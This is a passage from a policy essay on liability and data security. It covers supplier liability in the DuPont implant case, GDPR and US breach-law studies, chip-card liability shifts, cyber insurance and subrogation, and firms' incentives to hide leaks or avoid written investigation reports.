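### How liability cut off the supply of implant materials

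Liability can also keep small firms out of the market by scaring off their suppliers. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons discovered that the implants broke up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing a large number of lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants, which each contained five cents' worth of its material.

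DuPont faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $25,000 per plaintiff. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and other large suppliers did the same. Many suppliers that stayed in the market required implant makers to promise to cover their legal costs and prove in advance that they had the insurance and assets to do it.

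Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on new products by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients and doctors had lost confidence in those. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. The fall was also significant relative to patents by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so a general decline in demand for implants is unlikely to explain it. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

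Their model explains why the suppliers left instead of raising their prices. If each unit sold to implant makers adds an expected liability of *l*, the supplier raises the price by *l*/2. Once *l* exceeds the most that any implant maker would pay for the material, no price that a buyer would accept covers the liability, so the supplier stops selling. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its revenue from jaw implants, so it was far beyond that point.

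In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began a gradual recovery four to five years later. Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis illustrative, and they do not estimate the law's effect precisely. They put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but do not account for any injuries the lawsuits prevented.

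Small software firms depend on large suppliers in the same way. Suppose a firm that writes programs for clinics pays a database company $2,500 a year. If an attacker steals the clinics' records and the small firm goes bankrupt, the patients' lawyers will look for another defendant that can pay. The database company might win in court and still spend far more on its defense than it earned from the small firm. If such lawsuits became common, it could refuse to sell to small health care firms. A negligence rule alone would not reassure it, because a company can lose money even on cases it wins, as DuPont did.

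The implant case is a weaker argument against making firms liable for their own products. Patenting fell at firms of all sizes, so the study does not show that small ones were hit harder. Earlier research by Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in states that *reduced* doctors' liability, probably because doctors then had less reason to want safer devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their separate study of lawsuits against device makers, found no slowdown in the firms' patenting and signs that they later developed safer devices. The danger to innovation comes mainly from lawsuits against suppliers that earn little from a product and have no control over its design.

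### When small firms ought to leave

Oil and gas drilling in Texas provides the clearest example of a barrier that improved a market. Some of the state's many small drillers went bankrupt instead of paying for the environmental damage they had caused. In 2001 the state began requiring drillers to insure against those costs. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then produced less and had much better environmental records. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records than the small ones. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, but its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

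The Texas rule did burden small businesses, but those firms had been competing partly by leaving other people to pay for the damage, like the newcomer whose price covers 40 cents of risk when it imposes $2.00. A fall in the number of small firms is therefore not enough to condemn a liability rule. An assessment also has to count the harm done by the firms that left, which the GDPR studies omit.

Evidence about oil wells is less useful here than evidence about data leaks would be, partly because drilling damage is easier to trace. It usually stays near the well, where a state inspector can find it, while a data holder's customers are scattered and may never learn which company leaked their details. A small data holder can therefore avoid paying for the harm without going bankrupt, and requiring it to hold assets would not change that.

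### Should small firms be exempt?

The most common way to protect small firms is a size threshold. Australia's Privacy Act has long exempted most businesses with annual sales of A$3 million or less, but not small health care providers. California's privacy law, which sets fixed damages for leaks, applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. It also applies to smaller firms that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earn at least half of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Senator Warren's 2019 bill on criminal charges for executives sets the threshold at $1 billion in annual revenue.

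A threshold spares small firms both the legal work and the damages, but a firm's sales are a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In 2024 criminals published a huge collection of records, including Social Security numbers, from National Public Data, a background-check company that its owner ran from a home office in Florida. The company filed for bankruptcy that October, reporting assets of no more than $75,000 and acknowledging that hundreds of millions of people might be affected. Few large companies have leaked that much data. California's extra tests would cover a company that sells data, but a small firm that only stores the records of a million people could still be exempt.

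Exempting small firms from enforcement can remove the pressure to improve safety where it would save the most lives. The US workplace safety regulator does not routinely inspect workplaces with fewer than 11 workers, according to RAND, a research organisation. Yet *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) reports that workplaces with fewer than 20 workers account for most deaths at work and have much higher death rates than larger ones.

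A liability threshold could depend on how much data a firm holds rather than on the firm's size. RAND's *Releasing Small Firms from Superfund Liability* compares proposals to release small firms from liability for American toxic waste sites with a proposal to release any firm that had contributed only a little waste, whatever its size. A similar rule for leaks would exempt firms that hold fewer than, say, 5,000 records, with a lower limit for medical or financial data. It would exempt a village bakery with a mailing list but leave National Public Data fully liable. It would also give firms a reason to delete records to stay below the limit. The drawback is that a victim of a small leak would get nothing, even from a large company that could easily pay.

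Lower liability caps for small firms keep them liable but prevent a single leak from destroying them. However, they can badly weaken the incentive to invest in security. Under a $10 million cap, the data holder would be no more willing to buy the programme than a firm with only $10 million in assets, which goes without it even under a negligence rule. The same cap changes nothing for a firm with $1 million in assets, because it could never have paid more than $1 million. A cap therefore weakens incentives most for middle-sized firms that could have paid more than the cap. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers narrower relief, sparing small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline to report an attack, but not from fines for selling insecure products.

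Legislators can also scale the duties to the risk of the product. Just Security compares an established maker of medical devices with a talented novice who writes video games, and warns that strict liability for every bug could put the novice out of business and deter others. A risk-based rule would require much more of the device maker, even if it were the smaller firm. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, most manufacturers may assess their own products, but products in riskier categories may need an outside assessment. Product risk is a better guide to potential harm than firm size, but regulators have to classify products correctly and keep the list up to date. Even a game that looks harmless can expose its players' passwords, which thieves may then try on their bank accounts.

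Exemptions are most justified for hobbyists and open-source developers, because they are in DuPont's position with even less revenue. A volunteer whose free component ends up in a hospital program earns nothing from it, has no say in how the hospital uses it and may stop maintaining it if threatened with a lawsuit. The exemption could follow the 1998 law on implant materials, which shielded a supplier only if the supplier took no part in designing or making the finished product. Under that rule, a developer who publishes code would be exempt, but one who is paid to adapt it for the hospital would not.

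The exemption deprives victims of a source of compensation when the company that sold the finished product cannot pay. Vitek's patients sued DuPont because Vitek could not pay them. Victims lose little when the law exempts volunteers, who have little money to pay them. They lose much more if it also shields wealthy component suppliers, and legislators would then need to make sure that sellers of finished products could pay for the harm they risk causing.

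Shared security services let small firms split the fixed cost. Suppose ten firms like the newcomer, each with 100,000 customers, jointly buy the large firm's $600,000 programme for $60,000 each. The programme still prevents $100,000 of harm a year at each firm, so it is now worth buying. Each firm's service then costs society $1.60 per customer, the same as the large firm's. But one failure can expose all ten firms. In July 2021 criminals exploited a flaw in Kaseya software that many IT service providers used to manage their customers' computers, and spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses.

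Sharing the service does not solve the problem of limited assets. If each of the ten firms has only $1 million to lose, joining would save it $20,000 a year under strict liability and $40,000 under negligence, both less than the $60,000 price. The firms will join only if the law requires the precautions or ensures that they can pay for the whole $5 million of harm. If they can pay for all of it, joining saves each firm $40,000 a year after paying for the service.

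## Have liability and fines improved security where they were tried?

The firms in these examples buy security whenever it saves them money. No published study seems to test whether real firms do the same when they become liable for negligence. A clean test would compare security spending, leaks and harm between two similar groups of firms, only one of which could be made to pay damages to victims of careless leaks. California's statutory damages, in force since 2020, are the obvious candidate, but most large American firms have customers in California, which leaves few unaffected firms for comparison.

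Researchers have studied related policies rather than software liability itself, such as larger fines in Europe, US laws that require firms to disclose data breaches, and payment rules that decide who bears the cost of fraud. Some studies measured security spending, while others measured breaches or harm. A firm can spend more without becoming safer, and thieves can steal as many records in fewer breaches, so an effect on one measure does not establish an effect on the others.

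### Security hiring in Britain

British industries that dealt most with the data protection regulator advertised for more cybersecurity staff as its powers grew, according to *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023). The paper examines two changes. From 2015, the regulator no longer had to prove substantial damage or distress before fining firms for breaking the rules on electronic communications. In 2018, the GDPR raised the maximum fine for mishandling personal data from £500,000 to at least £17.5 million.

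One study ranked industries by how many of their firms the regulator had acted against, then compared the top quarter with the rest within the same local job markets. In the top quarter, the share of job adverts asking for security skills rose by 26 percent in 2016–2018 and by 52 percent in 2019–2020, relative to the rest. Only about one advert in a hundred asked for these skills to begin with, so the larger rise was about half a percentage point. The increase was concentrated in firms that handled a lot of data, which is consistent with a response to fines over personal data. New firms also became rarer in the top quarter, and closures became more common.

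The 2018 result is the more convincing of the two. The 2015 change was to electronic communications rules, which deal largely with unwanted marketing calls and emails and so give firms little reason to hire network engineers, and by 2016 firms knew the GDPR was coming. The 2015 effect is also less robust when manufacturing is left out, while the 2018 effect remains at 42 percent. But the GDPR brought new duties as well as bigger fines, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, and firms may have hired people to meet those duties. The exposed industries also started with a lower share of security job adverts than the others, so some of the rise may be catching up.

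The regulator fined only about five businesses a year between 2012 and mid-2018, and it issued fewer penalties after the maximum rose. If fines explain the hiring, firms were reacting to what they might have to pay, since very few ever paid a fine. Adverts also show only that firms tried to hire, and Koutroumpis and colleagues did not measure whether the firms had fewer leaks.

### Leaks and stolen records under the GDPR

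*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) measured leaks at American firms, some of which have to obey the GDPR because they handle Europeans' data. After enforcement began in 2018, these firms invested more than the others and became less likely to report a leak. The difference was about ten leaks a year and up to 34 million records. According to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, most of the drop was in hacking and malware incidents, which security spending ought to prevent.

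One weakness is the comparison group of firms in health care, banking and insurance, which already had strict data rules. Ransomware gangs attacked many hospitals after 2018, so part of the gap may have opened because the comparison firms did worse. There were also only ten leaks a year, so one or two large ones could account for most of the 34 million records.

Exposed firms lost between $42 billion and $76 billion in market value in the week GDPR enforcement began, while the avoided leaks saved firms between $205 million and $561 million a year. Even at the highest saving, covering the lowest loss would take 75 years. But investors were reacting to the whole GDPR, including its limits on using data, and the savings count only what firms spend on dealing with a leak. At the $50 of harm per record in the earlier example, avoiding leaks of 34 million records would add $1.7 billion a year to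 the benefits.

*The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) used a security company's collection of stolen data packages from 2017 to 2023 to compare packages from organisations in countries covered by the GDPR with packages from elsewhere. The number of packages from covered countries fell by about 60 percent, but the total number of records on offer showed no statistically significant change. After the first year, each package from a covered country held nearly 70 percent more records.

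Frailey argues that the GDPR made small organisations less attractive targets because they stored less data and protected it better, so thieves concentrated on large ones. British survey figures fit this. Organisations with fewer than 50 staff accounted for 95 percent of reported breaches in the 2017 survey and 48 percent in the 2022 survey, while the share from those with at least 250 staff rose from under 1 percent to about 24 percent.

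With 60 percent fewer packages, each 70 percent larger, the total number of records would fall by about a third. A few enormous leaks dominate any total of this kind, so a statistical test could easily miss a fall of that size. Frailey could also count only data that reached the online markets, so if gangs in Europe increasingly kept stolen files to extort their owners, the number of packages would fall even though the thefts continued.

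CNIL (2025), the French regulator, estimated that the EU gained between €585 million and €1.4 billion, with 82 percent going to companies. The estimate counts only the identity theft avoided because firms must tell people about leaks. CNIL enforces the law it was assessing. Firms also notify people only after a leak, so the benefit could arise even if their security had not improved.

### When American states let victims sue

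Between 2003 and 2018 every American state passed a breach notification law, and some of these laws let residents sue. Two teams used the same public list of breaches to test the effect of the right to sue, and reached opposite conclusions.

Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019), in *Fool Me Twice?*, followed 4,622 firms from their first recorded leak up to 2016. Firms had 0.054 fewer further leaks a year where the law let consumers sue. The paper reports this as a 50 percent reduction from an average of 0.108. But 0.108 is the constant in the regression, roughly the number of leaks the model predicts for a firm in a state with none of the legal provisions tested. The average in the paper's summary statistics is 0.036 leaks a year, which is smaller than the estimated reduction, so the 50 percent figure cannot describe a typical firm. The estimated reduction also shrinks to 0.039 once the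 regression allows for a steady trend over time. The results still show fewer further leaks where consumers could sue, but the size of the reduction is doubtful.

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) compared all leaks recorded from 2005 to 2019 in each state before and after its notification law. They found no significant change in the number of leaks or of records exposed, whether or not the law included a right to sue, and they describe these results as precise estimates of no effect.

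For notification laws in general, the figures imply 4 percent fewer leaks, with a margin of error running from a 24 percent fall to a 21 percent rise. For laws that let people sue, the range runs from a 42 percent fall to more than a doubling, so the figures don't rule out a substantial improvement.

Both teams also had to assign each leak to one state, although the laws protect a state's residents wherever the firm is based. An Ohio firm with Californian customers had to obey California's law years before Ohio passed its own. Firms in states without a law were therefore affected too, which would hide some of any real effect the laws had. Notification laws also make firms disclose leaks they would once have kept quiet, so recorded leaks could rise while actual leaks fell.

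Even a perfect version of either study would not show whether liability for negligence improves security. Vaaler and Greenwood describe these laws as giving a right to sue over late notification. A firm that left its server unpatched for a year but promptly notified its customers of a breach would owe nothing under such a provision, though the notice might prompt negligence lawsuits under other law.

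The evidence on identity theft is slightly better. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a fall between 2005 and 2010, but no significant change over the whole period to 2019. People notified of a breach can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, so the early fall may be due more to customers' precautions than to better security at firms.

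*Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports that firms in states with stricter notification laws, and firms at higher risk of a breach, increased their cyber-related investment. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* reports that firms held more cash after the laws passed, and that those which then suffered a breach cut investment. Holding cash is a sensible way to prepare for the cost of a breach, but it doesn't protect the people whose data the firm stores unless the firm spends it on security. In Britain, the firms that already held plenty of cash increased their security hiring most.

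### Rare penalties and loyal customers

American hospitals and insurers are very unlikely to pay a civil penalty under HIPAA, the health data law. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which advises such companies, calculated in *OCR Enforcement Activity* that since January 2024 the health department had announced penalties or settlements for 0.001 percent of the organisations it regulates. If the average payment were $1 million, the expected cost would be $10 per organisation. The risk is far higher for a hospital that has just had a large leak, and the regulator often investigates without imposing a penalty. No study seems to have tested whether HIPAA penalties reduce later leaks.

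Researchers have studied private lawsuits more, but they have mostly not asked whether the lawsuits improved security. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti analysed more than 230 federal breach lawsuits from 2000 to 2010 to find out which breaches lead to lawsuits and which lawsuits settle, according to the abstract Schneier reproduced in *The Effects of Data Breach Litigation*. Their results help to estimate a firm's expected liability, but don't show whether the defendants, or firms that watched them being sued, improved their security.

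Without much liability, the main penalty for a leak would have to come from customers and investors. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no evidence that revenue fell at an American retailer after a large breach became public. The study covers only one retailer, but its result is a serious problem for the theory behind notification laws, which relies on firms fearing lost sales. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) examined whether breached American firms hire more security staff, and Koutroumpis and colleagues summarise the response as limited.

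Investors react to breaches, and the law may make them react more strongly. Motoki and Pinto studied 62 breach announcements and found that, after the GDPR, shares of firms subject to stricter data rules fell by up to 5.3 percent more than those of other firms in the five days around the news. For a company worth $10 billion, that is up to $530 million, far more than most fines regulators have imposed. If the estimate holds up in a larger sample, a modest chance of a fine could have a large effect on managers who care about the share price. Earlier work that Vaaler and Greenwood cite found that such falls fade with time.

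### Making shops pay for counterfeit cards

Payment cards are a cleaner example of moving a loss from one party to another. A magnetic strip holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code each time, so a copy doesn't work at a chip reader. American banks usually bore the loss from counterfeit cards, so shops had little reason to buy chip readers.

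On 1 October 2015 the card networks made American shops without chip readers bear the loss when a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there, while shops with readers were generally exempt. Visa reported that the number of American shops accepting chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to 2.7 million, or 59 percent of storefronts, at the end of 2017. At shops that had upgraded, the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 76 percent in two years.

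Much of the fraud appeared elsewhere. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on cards used remotely, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The total went up by about $400 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so thieves changing their methods doesn't explain all of the rise in remote fraud, but a chip does not protect a purchase where the buyer types in the card number.

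The liability rule also does not fully explain the new readers. Banks were sending out chip cards at the same time, and the readers are no use without them. Buckman and colleagues point out that Target was among the first American adopters of chip technology after its 2013 breach, so at least one large retailer had another reason to switch. Fuel stations offer a rough comparison, because the networks twice postponed the rule for them, until April 2021. Replacing pumps is expensive, and many stations kept their old card readers in the meantime. Thieves kept exploiting those readers.

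The chip-card rule resembles negligence with an unusually clear standard of care. The network knows which terminal handled the payment, the bank can identify most of the counterfeit purchases, and the shop's contract determines who pays without a lawsuit. A shop deciding whether to buy a chip reader could look up last year's counterfeit losses, while a clinic deciding whether to install a patch has none of this information and may never be sued. Chip cards therefore show that firms respond when liability is nearly certain and the required precaution is obvious, which is a much easier case than most data leaks.

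The Cyentia Institute found that the median loss from a retail breach, adjusted for inflation, also fell, from $6.5 million in 2008 to $142,300 in 2024, while the median across all industries rose fifteenfold. Its researchers suspect that the card industry's security standard and chip cards limited what thieves could take, but they say the question deserves its own study.

Their caution is justified, because losses also fell in information services, where chip readers are hardly relevant. Across all industries, the 90th-percentile loss from a system intrusion fell from $221.3 million to $7.4 million, so something besides card rules was reducing losses from the biggest break-ins. The figures also count only the breached firms' losses. If a thief steals card numbers from one shop and uses them at an online one, the second shop's loss is not counted.

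### Who paid when a cash machine went wrong

An older comparison concerns how the United States and Britain treated bank customers who denied making withdrawals. In the United States, federal law requires the bank to show that the customer authorised the withdrawal, and generally limits the customer's loss to $50 if they report a lost card within two business days. For many years, British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying.

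Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who served as an expert in disputes over such withdrawals, concluded that the British rule had made security worse. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), he wrote that customers in Britain and some other European countries could almost never prove the bank wrong, so the banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had to pay for the failures and so spent the money more effectively.

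Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, explained this as moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Staff who know the bank will dismiss complaints have no reason to look for the fault behind them. Disputed withdrawals are useful evidence of a broken system, but the British rule encouraged banks to ignore them.

The comparison suggests that security budgets are a poor measure of liability's effect, since a study that counted only spending would have ranked the British banks as more careful. The two banking systems also differed in many other ways, and the comparison used no statistical controls and came largely from researchers who had seen British customers lose their cases. Liability is a persuasive explanation for the difference, but the size of its effect is unknown. American law could also place the loss on the bank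 without determining which of several companies had been careless, because the bank held both the money and the records of the withdrawal.

### Rewarding the people who write the code

None of these studies covers software vendors, because vendors have so rarely been liable that there is little to measure. An experiment with student programmers comes closest to testing whether incentives change the code itself. In *Security Incentivization* (2026), Rass, Pinzger and colleagues divided 84 students on a software course into 14 teams. Some teams could earn bonus points when automated scanners found fewer security problems per line of their code than before. The other teams were graded the same way, except that their bonus did not depend on security.

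The rewarded teams wrote code with a significantly lower density of security problems, by roughly a third on the usual reading of the statistical model. Both groups' code grew at a similar rate, so the lower density did not come from padding programs with extra lines. The improvement was clearer in server-side code than in the parts the user sees.

Although the paper's title mentions micropayments, the students received grade points, and they were not employees with a release deadline. The reward was for improvement, so a team could in principle gain by starting with careless code and tidying it up later. Most importantly, the same scanners determined the reward and measured the result. Such scanners can often spot a login flaw like the one in the clinic's program but would probably miss the timing flaw. If a vendor paid its programmers this way, its code might have fewer of the problems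 scanners detect and just as many of the others, though removing the easy ones would still make an unskilled attacker's work harder.

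## Could firms respond by insuring, concealing or litigating instead?

Firms can limit what liability costs them without improving their security, just as the students could have earned their bonus without making their programs much safer. A firm can insure against the damages, hide a leak, keep evidence from the victims' lawyers, or collect paperwork that will look good in court.

### When an insurer pays the damages

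Insurance need not weaken security. Suppose the data holder whose leak would do $50 million of harm is strictly liable and insures against the full loss. If the insurer can see whether the firm runs the $600,000 security programme, a fair premium is $1 million a year with the programme and $2 million without it, so the firm buys the programme. If the insurer can't see, it has to charge the same premium either way, so a fully insured firm gains nothing from the programme. The policy would then have to leave the firm at least $30 million of each loss to make the programme worth buying.

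Firms with few assets are the most likely to leave victims unpaid and the least likely to insure, because much of the premium for full cover would go toward liability they could never pay. In Shavell's example, that share is seven-tenths for someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If the data holder had only $10 million, it would pay $2 million a year for full cover, against expected losses of $400,000 without it. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about average costs never insures when its assets are smaller than the harm, and a cautious firm insures only if its assets exceed a certain level.

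Many firms buy cyber insurance, partly because it also covers their own costs, such as lost income, investigators and ransoms. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least four million American firms had cyber insurance in 2020, twice as many as in 2016.

### What cyber insurers check

A small business may get an automated insurance quote after giving only its revenue, industry and web domain (Woods, 2024, *Software Liability and Insurance*). Larger applicants answer longer questionnaires, which commonly ask about backups and multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password. A firm that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack, because the firm had said it used multi-factor authentication but had protected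 only its firewall with it. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

Firms can insure against only some losses. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Policies for software vendors usually exclude fraud and other intentional acts, and American law bars insurance against criminal fines and certain civil penalties.

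Insurers often know little about why breaches happen. Woods and colleagues found that one of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5 percent of claims. An underwriter interviewed for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) had rewritten the company's ransomware model after heavy losses in 2020, working from "my understanding and not from real data". Competition makes it harder for insurers to demand more, because a strict insurer can lose customers to a lax one. Early research predicted that insurers would reward firms for taking precautions, but according to *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, that prediction has not come true so far.

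Insurers seem to have helped more after attacks than before them. They run hotlines and negotiate discounts with investigators, typically of 30 percent. This help is valuable to a clinic with one technician, but it comes too late to stop the theft.

Insurers can therefore observe only some kinds of care. A questionnaire would have shown that Capita had an alarm system, but not that the company would take 58 hours to act on an alarm. Where insurers cannot check, the best safeguard is a large deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself. Legislators can also keep regulators' fines uninsurable, so that the firm always bears some of the cost.

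### Requiring insurance or assets

If firms with few assets won't insure voluntarily, the law can bar them from holding data until they buy insurance or have enough money of their own. Shavell (2005) compares these two rules in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The insurance rule he studies, which is also the usual one in American statutes, lets a firm count its own assets and insure only the shortfall.

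A newcomer with 100,000 customers and $1 million in assets, whose leak would do $5 million of harm, could not meet a $5 million asset requirement. Under the insurance rule, it can buy about $4.2 million of cover for about $167,000 a year. It also has a 4 percent chance of losing the $833,000 or so it has left after paying the premium, which costs it another $33,000 on average. The total is $200,000 a year, equal to the harm it should expect to cause, so it stays in business only if its service is worth that much.

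Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care. If they cannot, either may be better, because insurance can weaken firms' incentive to take care. The effect depends on how much the law makes firms insure. A data holder with $40 million in assets buys the security programme under strict liability. If the law made it insure the whole $50 million with an insurer that could not observe its care, it would have nothing at stake and would drop the programme. If it could count its own assets toward the requirement, it would need only about $10 million of cover, would still have nearly $40 million to lose, and would keep the programme.

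Shavell also finds that the best asset requirement is always below the full harm a firm could cause. A firm that owns almost enough to pay for that harm already behaves almost as it should, so excluding it does more damage than good. He thinks requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm can harm only its own customers, because those customers will consider the risk before buying. That assumes customers know the risk, and patients rarely do.

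Whether insurers would sell the cover is a harder question. No insurer would have covered every record held by National Public Data, a tiny background-check company. Refusal would have closed the company, which would probably have been the right result. But insurers might also refuse a careful young firm because checking it would cost more than the premium, and the law would then let insurers decide who may compete.

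In *Cyberensuring Security*, Hurwitz proposes pressuring firms to insure rather than requiring it. Firms would be strictly liable for breaches, and a regulator would set damages for each type of harm. Uninsured firms would pay a multiple of the set damages, while insured firms would owe only the harm that victims could prove. The multiple would not deter a firm that cannot pay even the set damages. The reward for insuring may also be too generous, since few victims can prove any loss. In the clinic example, provable fraud came to $200,000 out of an assumed $2 million of harm.

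An insurance requirement is more promising if legislators base the required coverage on the number and sensitivity of the records a firm holds, let the firm count its own assets toward it, and make the insurer test the firm's security before issuing the policy. A firm could then lower its premium by deleting records.

### Letting insurers claim from vendors

When a clinic's insurer pays for a data leak that faulty software caused, the vendor usually pays nothing. Woods wants insurers to recover these payouts from negligent vendors through subrogation, in which the insurer takes over the customer's claim. Woods is an academic who also works for Coalition, which sells cyber insurance and would gain from the change.

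In a rare attempt to hold a software vendor liable, the insurer Ace American sued Accellion, the maker of a file-transfer product, over a customer's $2 million ransom and $375,000 in expenses and legal fees. The insurer alleged that Accellion had negligently failed to tell the customer about vulnerabilities. Accellion replied that its contract limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid, about $42,000. The two sides settled without any payment.

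Woods would invalidate licence terms that waive an insurer's right to sue, and would stop courts from reducing the damages a vendor owes because the victim had insurance. He would also favour the insurer when the damages don't cover both its losses and the victim's. Suppose a clinic loses $150,000, its policy pays $100,000, and a court orders the vendor to pay $75,000. Under the usual American approach, the clinic would first recover its remaining $50,000 and the insurer would get $25,000. Under the rule Woods leans towards, the insurer would take the whole $75,000, which gives it a stronger reason to sue.

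Insurers have evidence that individual victims lack, because they can compare claims from firms that use a product with claims from firms that don't. In one insurer's data, firms with a particular VPN product exposed to the internet were three times as likely to make a claim. Woods warns courts against holding the vendor responsible for two-thirds of the losses on that basis, because firms that choose the product may also be careless in other ways.

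The proposal depends on other reforms. Ending the waivers would achieve little if the contract still limited damages to $42,000. Some insurers also cover the vendors they would have to sue. If the claims became large, insurers might stop covering vendors, as they did with pollution, because one flaw can produce thousands of claims at once. Premiums might also fall most for customers who use the least secure software, since their insurers would have the best chance of recovering money from vendors. A deductible for the customer would limit that effect, and a cap on what a vendor owes for a single flaw would make the risk easier to insure.

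### Hiding the leak

Suppose a firm finds a leak that nobody outside knows about. Reporting it costs R in fines, damages and lost business. Hiding it costs nothing unless the leak comes out anyway, which happens with probability d, and the firm then pays C in total. A firm that looks only at the money reports the leak if

R < dC, or C > R/d.

If R is $10 million and d is 20 percent, a firm caught hiding a leak must pay the original $10 million plus a separate penalty of more than $40 million, for a total of more than $50 million. The table shows how this penalty changes. The discount applies only to firms that report.

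| Rule | Cost of reporting | Separate penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Leak costs $10M, 20% chance of discovery | $10M | $40M |
| Penalty for the leak doubles | $20M | $80M |
| 40% discount for prompt reporting | $6M | $20M |
| Chance of discovery rises to 50% | $10M | $10M |

Legislators who raise the penalty for leaks have to raise the penalty for hiding them in proportion. Existing penalties for hiding leaks may be far too low. Australian Clinical Labs paid A$4.2 million for poor security and A$1.6 million for being slow to assess and report the leak. If those were the only sums at stake, a firm would gain from reporting on time only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 72 percent, though a court would presumably punish deliberate hiding more severely than delay.

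Fines are also limited by what the firm can pay. With the first row's figures, no fine can get a firm with assets under $50 million to report. One answer is to prosecute the people who decide on a cover-up, since the threat of prison does not depend on the firm's assets.

Discounting the penalty for a leak could weaken the incentive to prevent leaks. Under a negligence rule, however, the data holder buys the security programme once a leak would cost it $15 million, so it would still buy the programme with a 40 percent discount as long as the full penalty exceeded $25 million.

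Firms can also avoid reporting leaks by not looking for them. Suppose a firm learns of a leak only when an outsider finds it, which happens 20 percent of the time. If the firm installed a monitoring system that caught every leak, and then reported them all, its expected payments would rise from $80,000 to $400,000 a year. A penalty for knowingly hiding leaks gives firms another reason not to look, because a firm can't knowingly hide a leak it never found. Most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought the problem was more theoretical than real, at least for security tests before a breach, because the benefits of testing outweigh the legal risk. The law can give firms more reason to look by counting the reporting deadline from the day a careful firm would have noticed the leak.

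A thief who offers to delete stolen records and stay silent is selling the firm an escape from liability, so the ransom gives criminals a share of the penalty. With no separate penalty for hiding a leak, the firm in the first row would pay up to $8 million for silence, and up to $16 million if the penalty for leaks doubled. Criminals understand that liability gives them leverage. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV reported one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to disclose the attack, although the deadline it cited had not yet taken effect.

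Concealment can begin with one employee. In Shostack's *The costs of liability*, a blog post about a British proposal to fine doctors who lost laptops holding patient data, a commenter objected that staff facing criminal liability would stop telling their bosses about their mistakes. This is only a reader's remark, but the same reasoning applies to firms. Sparing employees who report a loss promptly would help, as would reducing the firm's penalty for each day sooner that it reports.

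### Keeping the investigation secret

After a breach, a firm needs to know how the attackers got in. A victim's lawyer wants the same information, and American courts can order the firm to hand over its documents. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects work done in anticipation of a lawsuit. Firms therefore often have their lawyers hire and direct the technical investigators.

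In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over its investigators' report on a data breach, partly because the bank had already hired the same investigators for similar work before the breach. Many lawyers responded by not having reports written. Schwarcz and colleagues drew on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, and found that none of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written final report. About half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

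When lawyers do allow a report, they edit it. A former investigator described two or three days of argument over whether a report could describe a particular server as vulnerable. Some lawyers keep recommendations out of writing, because a firm that adopted only three of nine would look careless if one of the other six could have stopped the next attack. They are also more willing to document incidents in which the firm behaved well, so the worst failures are the most poorly documented.

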